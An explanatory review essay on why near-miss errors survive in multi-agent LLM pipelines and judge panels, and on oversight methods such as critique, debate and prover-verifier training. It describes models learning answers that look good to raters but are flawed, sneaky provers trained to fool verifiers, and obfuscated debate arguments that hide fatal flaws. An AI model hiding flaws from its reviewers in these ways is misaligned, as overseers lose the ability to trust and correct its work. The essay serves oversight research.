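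The experiment also included no gross errors, such as a cost ten times too high, and no changes below 5 percent, so it can't show that near misses get through more often than gross errors. Singh and Pawar didn't report how many correct numbers the models flagged, so Qwen may have caught more errors partly because it flagged more numbers overall, including correct ones.

### A check at the end or at every handover

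In their last experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no checks, with a check after the last agent, and with a check at each of the three handovers between agents. The checker was again a program that compared numbers with reference values, this time allowing a difference of 2 percent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
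| Reports free of altered numbers | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks at handovers made a large difference, but the comparison with the end check was not quite fair. The end check could flag an altered number but couldn't get it corrected, so it was bound to do about as well as no check at all. The experiment does show that catching an error achieves little if nobody acts on it, but a system that sent a flagged report back to the researcher might do much better.

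In the Boeing example, checking at handovers makes the error easier to fix. A program that finds $71.2 billion in the researcher's text has to replace only one number. By the end of the pipeline, somebody would also have to correct the growth rate and remove the explanation about supply chains.

Even with checks at each handover, agents did not always use the correction. The program intervened 266 times, but in 87 of these cases the next agent dropped the wrong number without putting in the right one, leaving a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar give these gaps as the main reason for the lower quality score. False alarms do not explain it, since only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct number.

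The quality score is also a plausibility check, because the scoring model assessed internal consistency without having the correct figures. A smooth report with a false cost could therefore score higher than an accurate report with a gap. The scores also seem noisy. Reports from the pipeline with an end check scored 0.28 points higher than unchecked reports, even though the end check changed nothing in them. That difference is larger than the 0.23 points by which reports with handover checks scored below unchecked reports.

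### Why three checks caught little more than one

To predict survival, Singh and Pawar multiply the escape rates of the three handover checks, which is correct if the checks are independent:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

On this calculation, 10.6 percent of the altered numbers should have escaped every check. In fact, the checks together caught 76.9 percent, so 23.1 percent escaped, more than twice the prediction. (The survival rate of 16.2 percent is lower than this, probably because some uncaught numbers dropped out of the text.)

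The check on the researcher's text caught 261 of the 346 numbers (75.4 percent) on its own. The two later checks caught only 5 of the 85 it missed. Independent checks with the same escape rates would have caught about 48.

All three checks ran the same kind of program, so an error that one check missed was likely to get past the others. For example, the program could fail to match a number recorded as 71,200 with "$71.2B" in the text. Closeness to the truth doesn't explain why the checks missed these errors, because the changes to dollar amounts were far larger than the 2 percent the program allowed. The program could also have missed a cost ten times too high if it couldn't match the format. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks between agents, adds that the agents' failures are also linked, because later agents reuse earlier output.

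The escape rates are also misleading because they are shares of all 346 numbers, including those that were no longer in the text when the check ran. The table's last column gives the catch rate for the numbers still in the text, assuming the program could catch only those.

| Text checked | Altered numbers still in it | Caught, out of all 346 | Caught, out of those still in it |
|---|---|---|---|
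| Researcher's | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst's | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer's | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The analyst's text was therefore almost as easy to check as the researcher's. The writer's text was harder to check, but not nearly as hard as an escape rate of 89.3 percent suggests. The numbers that reached this stage may also have been the ones the program had trouble reading.

The program caught 75.4 percent of the altered numbers, but 70.2 percent of all the altered numbers still appeared in the analyst's text afterward. At least three in five of the numbers it caught must therefore have appeared again. The analyst may have ignored the correction or mentioned the old number only to say that it was wrong, and counting the surviving numbers doesn't show which happened. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar problem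 in a test with three travel-planning agents, where an agent that pointed out another's mistake could be marked as having made it.

### A chain that reduced errors

Errors can also fade as agents rewrite each other's work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models write about ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model was given the original question and all the earlier answers. Over three models, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 on a scale of 0 to 1. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the models removed or damaged some true material along with the false.

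The researchers also matched each claim with its closest counterpart in the next answer and sorted the results.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next model corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed false | 21.3% |
| It stayed in a weaker form, closer to the facts | 19.4% |
| It disappeared | 11.4% |
| It got worse | 7.3% |
| It was true, but the next model distorted or removed it | 3.8% |
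| It changed into a different claim | 1.6% |

Few claims got worse, which is evidence against the idea that errors naturally grow as they pass from agent to agent. But a claim can move closer to the facts and still be false, so some of the improvement could be gross errors turning into near misses. That would lower the score but leave errors that are harder to catch. This is only a possibility, because Jamshidi and colleagues did not measure how far each claim was from the truth.

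The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Judging by the average scores, GPT-5.3 was always first in the chain in the main runs and Llama 3 was always last in the chains of three, so part of the fall could reflect the difference between the models. When the researchers varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338, while GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first. Coming later in the chain seems to help, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The study's design also included planted errors, but the paper gives no results for them, so it doesn't trace a known error through the whole chain.

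The difference in subject matter may explain much of the contrast with Singh and Pawar's pipeline. A model can correct a false statement about DNA from memory, but it is less likely to remember what a company spent in a particular year. The agents in that pipeline also saw only the previous agent's text, so they couldn't consult anything earlier.

### When agents copy errors they could have caught

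An agent can copy an error even when it has the right evidence. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model received a message from an earlier agent along with its own evidence, such as retrieved passages. In 297 of the 2,667 cases that the model answered correctly from the evidence alone, or 11.1 percent, it gave a wrong answer after seeing the message. The rate reached 32 percent for one combination of model and task.

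Gong and colleagues examined 82 of these changes and found that the receiver had copied the earlier agent's exact wrong answer in 77, so the message had done more than confuse the receiver. Neither having the receiver answer before it saw the message nor labelling the message as unverified output from a tool prevented the copying. Telling the receiver exactly where the error was helped most, while a general warning helped less.

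Removing wrong messages recovered some correct answers, but removing correct messages lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A system therefore needs a checker to identify wrong messages, since isolating the agents would block the correct ones too. That checker may also fail to detect near misses.

Agents similarly fail to use evidence in longer tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs, mostly from two multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. When agents did respond to a problem, they never fully removed the error. They typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

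### How one error reaches many agents

In a group where agents read each other's messages, an error can spread to more agents in each round. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this with equations like those for an infectious disease. Let *β* be the chance that an agent holding a claim passes it to an agent that reads its output in a given round, and *δ* the chance that an agent drops the claim. While few agents hold the claim, it tends to grow if

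*β* × *ρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

Here *A* is a table of who reads whom, and *ρ*(*A*), its *spectral radius*, measures how strongly messages can circulate and reinforce themselves. In a group of five agents who all read each other, *ρ*(*A*) is 4. If four of them exchange messages only with the fifth, a coordinator, it is 2. The researchers estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025 for the first group. The left side is then 1.48, about 60 times the right side, so the claim should spread quickly.

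In a one-way chain, no message ever comes back, so *ρ*(*A*) is zero and the condition predicts no growth. Yet a planted item reached 92 percent of the agents in a chain. The condition describes whether a claim can keep reinforcing itself, but a claim can reach the end of a chain if each agent passes it on once. For a pipeline like Singh and Pawar's, the chance of copying at each handover matters more than the growth condition.

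Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in these tests and counted an agent as infected if it repeated the codeword. A codeword is neither true nor false, so these estimates measure how text spreads, not how readily agents accept a near-miss error. The equations also fitted runs with false claims, though less closely.

In another test, the researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. Every agent adopted it in five of the six systems, and 89.2 percent did in the sixth. The notice is closer to a near miss because it was presumably once true, but the agents may have adopted it because they are supposed to follow their instructions. Elsewhere in the study, a plainly stated falsehood mostly died out, but the way a claim was presented could greatly affect how far it spread.

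How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two systems with a coordinator, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10 to 16 percent. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, when they planted errors in six kinds of workflow. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when all the agents that read the shared input saw the error, but only by about 2 to 4 points when a single agent saw it. A mistake in a drug label that every agent reads should therefore do more damage than the same mistake in one agent's notes, whether the wrong dose is 45 mg or 300 mg.

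Xie and colleagues also tested a filter that checked messages between agents. When it could detect false claims but not block them, only 3.1 percent of runs ended without the error, compared with 2.2 percent with no filter. Singh and Pawar's end check failed for much the same reason.

### Evidence on near misses in particular

Persistence has the best evidence for near misses. Singh and Pawar altered numbers, most of them by 15 to 40 percent, and without checks about 61 percent of all the altered numbers reached the final report. The evidence that near misses change form is weaker. The Boeing example shows how this can happen, but missing numbers could partly explain the falling catch rates. Multiplication has the least evidence, because Xie and colleagues measured it mainly with codewords and with a notice that agents had reason to obey.

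None of these experiments put near misses and gross errors through the same pipeline to see which went further. The closest comparison comes from the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. When an agent had misread or ignored something it was shown, a median of 8.5 steps passed before the failure appeared, compared with 5 when an agent had made something up. Misreadings may often be closer to the truth than inventions, so near misses may travel further. But the figures come from only 10 misreadings and 25 inventions, a language model classified the errors, and an invented fact can also be close to the truth.

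## Is closeness to the truth the cause, or something that goes with it?

Near misses often differ from gross errors in more than their distance from the truth. They may involve a different kind of mistake, come from a stronger model or be written in smoother prose, and any of these could be why a checker accepts them. If so, a gross error with the same feature would get through just as easily.

### Errors that leave something out

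The kind of mistake made a large difference in *Critical or Compliant?*, where people and models looked for planted flaws in chains of reasoning. Each of 800 people read one model-written argument about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable, then said whether the reasoning contained an error. Six models checked the same arguments.

| Planted flaw | Caught by people | Caught by models (lowest to highest) |
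|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also flagged 15.5 percent of the arguments that had no planted flaw. Their catch rate for missing premises was therefore only 24 percentage points above their false-alarm rate, compared with more than 50 points for the other two flaws.

An argument with a missing premise is arguably close to the sound version, because everything it still contains may be true. But some of the missing premises may have been too obvious to need stating, in which case leaving them out was hardly an error. Detection also depended on the wording of the prompt, which didn't change how close the arguments were to the truth. Models caught 31 percent of the omissions with a general prompt and 79 percent with one that described the possible kinds of error, while the false-alarm rate stayed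 at 20 percent.

Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in judges of clinical notes. They checked notes against transcripts of the consultations, then removed one fact from some copies and added or altered one in others. A model judge scored each flawed note and its original separately. The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, varying what they told it to check, how it answered and how many times they asked. Counting ties as half, the judge ranked the flawed note below the original 79 to 94 percent of the time when they had added or altered a fact, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when they had removed one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Two of the versions showed the same gap with a judge from a different model family.

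Changing the judging procedure reversed which errors were harder to detect. In one test, a model listed the facts in the transcript and then searched the note for each of them. The resulting score ranked the pair correctly 82 percent of the time for omissions, but only about two-thirds of the time for additions and alterations. The method was useless for flagging bad notes, because it flagged almost every sound note too. But both judges were given the same notes, so closeness to the truth can't explain why omissions were harder for one and easier for the other. Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine, and a list of facts gives it something to look for.

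Strictly speaking, an omission falls outside the definition of a near miss, because a note that leaves out an allergy makes no false claim. Comparing the whole note with a complete one doesn't settle whether it is close to the truth, because leaving out a few words can greatly change the treatment.

Some of Fox and colleagues' results do look like an effect of distance. The best of their eight judges ranked the pair correctly 69 percent of the time when no trace of the fact remained, 61 percent when a fragment survived and 53 percent when the note still stated the fact in full elsewhere. A note is closer to the complete one when more of the fact survives. However, a note that states a fact once instead of twice may not be wrong. The researchers also removed the same fact to different degrees in 45 pairs of notes. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference in how often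 judges flagged the notes could have been due to chance.

Omissions aren't always the hardest errors to catch, either. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted eight kinds of fault, including skipped laboratory checks, in records of AI agents working with patient files. Wrongly reported values were the hardest for the judges to detect. However, *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that judges detected most of the false findings planted in radiology reports but undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one.

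It seems best to treat omissions as a separate kind of error, which can be slight or serious. A study that counts every omission as a "subtle" error will make closeness to the truth look more important than it is.

### Judges that make the same mistake

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have given that answer itself. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors, with adjusted odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

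The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a judge accepts half of other models' wrong answers, its odds of accepting one are 0.5/0.5, or 1. With an odds ratio of 2.32, its odds of accepting one of its own wrong answers would be 2.32, which is an acceptance rate of 2.32/3.32, or 70 percent. With an odds ratio of 8.53, the rate would be about 90 percent, so even then the judge would accept its own errors less than twice as often as other models' errors.

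Jin and colleagues' statistical model adjusts the ratios because some judges accept more answers of every kind, and some models make errors that any judge is more likely to accept. Since all six judges saw the same 20,394 wrong answers, the answers' distance from the truth can't explain why each judge favoured its own.

Part of the effect could come from the judges preferring familiar wording. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the judges' preference for their own answers was 7 percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong, so familiar wording doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. But the result varied a lot between models. Measured by odds ratios, four of the six showed no extra preference for their own wrong answers, and none of the six results was significant after correction for multiple tests.

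Another test points more clearly to a shared blind spot. When the models reanswered questions they had got wrong, without seeing their first answers, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79 percent of the time. More rounds of checking didn't help much. After each model revised its answers over five rounds, using its own verdicts as feedback, 67 to 96 percent of the answers that began wrong ended up wrong and accepted, depending on the dataset.

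All six models were small and all the questions were about medical images, so the odds ratios may be quite different for a stronger model judging text. But the mechanism could apply to errors of any size. A model that has learned an incorrect maximum dose of 300 mg has no basis for rejecting 300 mg when it checks its own output.

### Do different judges miss different errors?

Using a second model as the judge does not fully solve this problem, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed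 on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) showed in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent.

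Newer studies have similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

Researchers often summarise this overlap as the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the actual panel:

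*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5. Choosing judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

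In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the errors of the three strong judges overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent on research reports and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. This overlap measures how often the judges were wrong on the same item. The 60 and 87 percent above measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so the low overlap does not make these judges a clear exception.

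The judges' errors could also be correlated despite the low overlap. Their balanced accuracy suggests that they were wrong on roughly 5 to 9 percent of the research items and 11 to 15 percent of the coding items. If "overlap" means the proportion of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with these error rates would overlap by only about 4 percent on research items and 7 percent on coding items. The actual overlap was three to four times as high.

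GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three judges on the coding tasks, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. One judge can't wrongly reject the work on a requirement that another wrongly accepts, because the work either meets the requirement or doesn't. The judges could therefore share many more of their wrong acceptances than the overall figures suggest.

Different judges might miss the same errors because those errors are close to the truth or because the judges had similar training, so shared errors don't show whether closeness is the cause. Errors that only one judge misses are more informative, because the other judges caught them despite any closeness to the truth. None of these studies measured whether the wrong answers that models agreed on were the closest to the right ones.

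### Absurd claims that nobody checked

In 2023, the plaintiff's lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. When the court asked for copies, the plaintiff's lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written, and the judge called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish". The citations looked ordinary, but a lawyer who read that text carefully or searched for the case should have rejected it.

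The commercial AI scribes made a similarly obvious mistake when they recorded physical examinations in notes on telephone calls. Fox and colleagues report that the invented examinations appeared in the part of the note that a clinician signs and later readers treat as observed fact. Even published test data can contain absurd claims, such as the impossible speed-skating record in ClashEval's answer key.

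These errors survived because nobody made even a simple check at the right moment. In the survival formula, a missing check has a catch rate of zero at every distance from the truth, so near misses gain no advantage over gross errors, and the mix of errors leaving the pipeline is the same as the mix that entered. But famous cases are a poor guide to how common each kind of error is, because they include only errors that people eventually found, and absurd ones make better stories. People may never notice a near miss, such as a leaflet that says 45 mg instead of 30.

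A check may also not cover the part of the work that contains the error. Ghafouri tested this by giving six model judges different amounts of information about the same work. Each faulty record was a copy of a correct one with a single fault added, such as a potassium or magnesium dose ten times too high or too low. In many of the faulty records, the agent's final answer stayed the same.

When a fault left the final answer unchanged, judges given only that answer flagged faulty and correct records equally often. They flagged more than half of the correct records, so they were not lenient. When they were also given the agent's actions, they flagged faulty records 46 to 49 percentage points more often than correct ones. Adding the data the agent had retrieved widened the gap to 81 points. MedGemma, a medical model, was the only one of the six judges to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

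### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out whether distance from the truth itself matters, researchers would need to vary it while keeping everything else the same. They could start with true sentences that each contain one number and have a known source. A program would then multiply or divide the number by 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 10. For example, a dose of 30 mg would become 45 mg when multiplied by 1.5 and 300 mg when multiplied by 10.

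Using a program would prevent a model's writing style from varying with the size of the error. Tone can affect detection. When *Critical or Compliant?* reworded its arguments, people reported an error in 50.4 percent of the cautious ones and 40.5 percent of the confident ones. These rates seem to include arguments without planted flaws, so confident wording may partly have made people less suspicious of all the arguments, flawed or not. The program would also have to preserve the number's format, since models often dismissed an added minus sign as a typing error.

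Each checker would see only one version of a sentence, mixed in with unaltered sentences to measure false alarms. Some checkers would get no source, some the right source, and some a related but wrong passage. If near misses get through mainly because they look plausible, the effect of distance from the truth should shrink sharply when the checker has the right source. If much of the effect remained, the checkers would probably be treating small differences as unimportant or failing to notice them.

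The experiment would also have to separate closeness from plausibility. Before the test, other people could rate how believable each version seemed without seeing the source. The most useful cases would be those where the closer error is less plausible. For the drug sold in 15 mg tablets, 40 mg is closer than 45 mg to the correct 30 mg, but a pharmacist would find it less believable. The 40 mg error should get through more often if closeness matters, and the 45 mg error if plausibility does.

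To test the effect of authorship, several models could each write their own versions of the sentences, the program could change the numbers, and every model could then judge all the versions. Because the program, rather than the models, would make these errors, the researchers would also need to collect the models' natural mistakes, measure how far each was from the truth and repeat the cross-judging used by Jin and colleagues.

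The sample would have to be large. In NumPert, GPT-5's catch rates for numbers raised by a tenth and for random numbers differed by only 2.8 percentage points. A study that used different claims at each distance from the truth would need about 2,100 claims per distance to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Testing several versions of the same claim on separate copies of a model would reduce that number.

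The same sentences could then go through a pipeline twice, once with its checks on and once with them off. If near misses outlasted gross errors only when the checks were on, the checks would be the cause. If near misses also lasted longer with the checks off, models must be more likely to repeat a slightly wrong number or to correct a wildly wrong one as they rewrite the text.

Existing studies contain most of these parts, but none combines them. ClashEval changed the answer to each question by graded amounts, but it tested whether models would follow a wrong document, often when told to use it. Aarnes and Setty measured distance from the truth and supplied the evidence, but their results by distance included claims that were already false for other reasons. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* compared strong recent judges on real work, but it didn't sort the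 errors by size.

Ghafouri comes closest in design, because each faulty record has a correct twin and the judges' access to evidence varies in steps. Only 18 of the 416 faulty records contain a wrong dose, which is far too few to measure how detection changes with distance from the truth, but it would be simple to add doses that are wrong by a factor of 1.5.

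## How should oversight be designed if small errors are the ones that survive?

A reviewer can check whether a dose should be 30 or 45 mg by reading the drug's label, but much of the work that developers want from AI systems has no such reference. A person judging a long proof or a large program may lack the time or the knowledge to check all of it. *Scalable oversight* means methods of supervising AI work that is too long or too hard for people to check unaided. Developers need them for training as well as for use, because they often train models on human ratings. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if raters don't check answers carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed.

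A reviewer who can't check everything has to judge the rest by plausibility, and near misses are more plausible than obvious falsehoods. Critique, debate and prover-verifier training are all meant to replace one large judgement with a small comparison that the reviewer can make.

### Critique

In critique, a model points out specific flaws in an answer and a person decides whether they are real. The method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. A pharmacist may read past "45 mg" in a ten-page summary, but she can easily check it if a comment points out that the label gives 30 mg. However, the critic has to detect the error first, and without a source it has the same trouble with near misses as any other model judge.

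Saunders and colleagues trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They asked reviewers to list all the flaws they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight suggestions from the model. Writers had planted a hard-to-detect flaw in some of the summaries. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time with the suggestions. That is a large improvement, but they still missed more than half of these flaws.

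Reviewers also reported more false flaws when they had help. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 73 percent of the unaided criticisms valid and 71 percent of the aided ones, but aided reviewers wrote more criticisms. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Unaided reviewers found something to criticise in 54 percent of the summaries the model had written itself, and aided reviewers did so in 78 percent. The largest increase was in minor flaws. Most of the model's criticisms were about material the summary left out.

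A model can also detect a flaw that it can't describe. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were worse at explaining what was wrong with an answer than at telling good answers from bad ones, and the gap showed no clear sign of closing in larger models. A system that asks only for written critiques therefore misses some of the flaws the critic can detect. It could also record the critic's verdict on each answer, and send a person any answer that the critic rates as flawed but can't explain why.

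In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then used the altered programs to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that critiques code. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python programming experience, spent around 50 minutes reviewing each program but caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

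CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. In general, models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance was best for training. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

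McAleese and colleagues also tested a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not computer code, that one human reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, reviewers who saw the critique found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24 percent of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 percent of the time. The comparison exaggerates the benefit because the 24 percent covers only flagged answers. The 24 percent figure also means that about three in four of the critic's flags did not reveal a serious problem.

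Both studies deliberately used flaws that were hard to find, and McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to confirm that a critic missed each inserted bug at least once in three tries. Neither study sorted its flaws by distance from the truth, so the results show that critique helps with subtle errors, but not whether it narrows the gap between near misses and gross errors.

### Debate

A critique can itself be a near miss, such as a plausible complaint about a correct line, and debate allows a reply to it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each model for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

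One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows why a single wrong step should be enough for the honest side to win. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose a dishonest debater says 169, which few judges would find suspicious. The debater must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The opponent points to that half, the debater splits it again, and so on. The table shows some steps in one such debate.

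| Range in dispute | Debater's count | True count | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 169 | 168 | 0.6% |
| 1–500 | 96 | 95 | 1.1% |
| 1–250 | 54 | 53 | 1.9% |
| 1–125 | 31 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 63–125 | 13 | 12 | 8.3% |
| 87–94 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 91 alone | 1 | 0 | – |

After ten splits, the only remaining question is whether 91 is prime. The error stays at one prime while the range shrinks, so a near miss becomes a plain falsehood. The judge has to check that the counts add up at each step and that 91 is 7 × 13, but doesn't have to notice that 169 is slightly too high.

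Irving and colleagues tested only a toy version of debate, in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two competing models chose which six pixels it saw.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises later experiments with language models, including two from 2024 by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model defend a right or wrong answer assigned at random. They were also more accurate when the debaters were more capable. Khan and colleagues mainly used questions about stories, while Kenton and colleagues included maths, coding and logic puzzles. But a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate, according to *Prover-Verifier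 Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

These experiments mostly measured whether the judge picked the right answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that a right answer doesn't show whether the winning debater found the real flaw or persuaded the judge with a bad argument.

### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest debater can defeat an argument by pointing out one wrong step, but only if they can find it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

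Their simplest illustration also involves primes. Suppose a huge number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims must be false, but neither knows which. Any range the honest debater challenges will almost certainly contain no factor. In the earlier example, by contrast, splitting the range exposed the error because the opponent could count the primes in each half and so knew which half to challenge.

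Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking ten finds it only 1 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of finding it requires checking 950.

The judge can't reject all long arguments, because an honest argument may also need many steps. Barnes and Christiano describe honest arguments about physics that already had around 30 parts when they were less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a part to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

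An obfuscated argument is a near miss in its reasoning, because almost every step is correct even if the conclusion is completely wrong. The remedy for a short argument is to check all of it. For example, a program can compare every figure in a 40-figure patient leaflet with the label, without any debate. Debate is meant for arguments too long to check this way, which are also the ones where a flaw is easiest to hide.

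### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. A prover model divides its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator model assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim and marks its probability as too high or too low. If the direction is right, the prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error. If it is wrong, the prover loses points in the same proportion.

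Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither model knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails, and give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover picks a claim and says that 90 percent is too low. Nine times in ten, the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten, it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The prover's average gain is

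0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The estimator has defeated the argument without finding its flaw. In the full version, the models divide the chosen claim again and repeat the process until they reach one that a person can judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, counter a dishonest prover using computation comparable to the prover's. This holds only if the prover divides the argument into a few claims at a time, because their bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each additional claim.

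An estimator could also defeat a correct argument by giving every step a small chance of being wrong. The proof therefore protects an honest prover only if the prover's argument is stable. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being changed from its true value. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the probability that its conclusion changes is never more than *ρ* × *ε*, so a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

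For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the conclusion is that most studies do. To cancel that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all studies) would have to be overturned. If those studies are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, so *ρ* is 4. A proof in which all 100 steps must be right is much more fragile. If one unknown step is wrong, the conclusion is certain to fail, but each step has only a 1 percent chance of being the wrong one, so *ρ* is 100.

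The method rejects arguments that are too fragile, including correct ones, because it can't distinguish fragile correct arguments from false ones. It therefore catches hidden flaws but also raises false alarms, which are the biggest problem for long proofs and exact calculations, where a single error can ruin the result. The prover can sometimes avoid a false alarm by finding a less fragile argument. For a program, that might mean providing many overlapping tests, so that the argument doesn't depend on any one of them.

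These guarantees are mathematical and don't show that real models would learn to debate this way. An earlier version of the paper also had a subtle error in its proof. It defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, which invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and corrected the mistake.

### Training models to write checkable answers

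Prover-verifier training teaches a model to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner and colleagues showed why this might be needed by training a model on school maths problems and rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models.

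The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The next verifier also trained on these solutions, which made it harder to fool.

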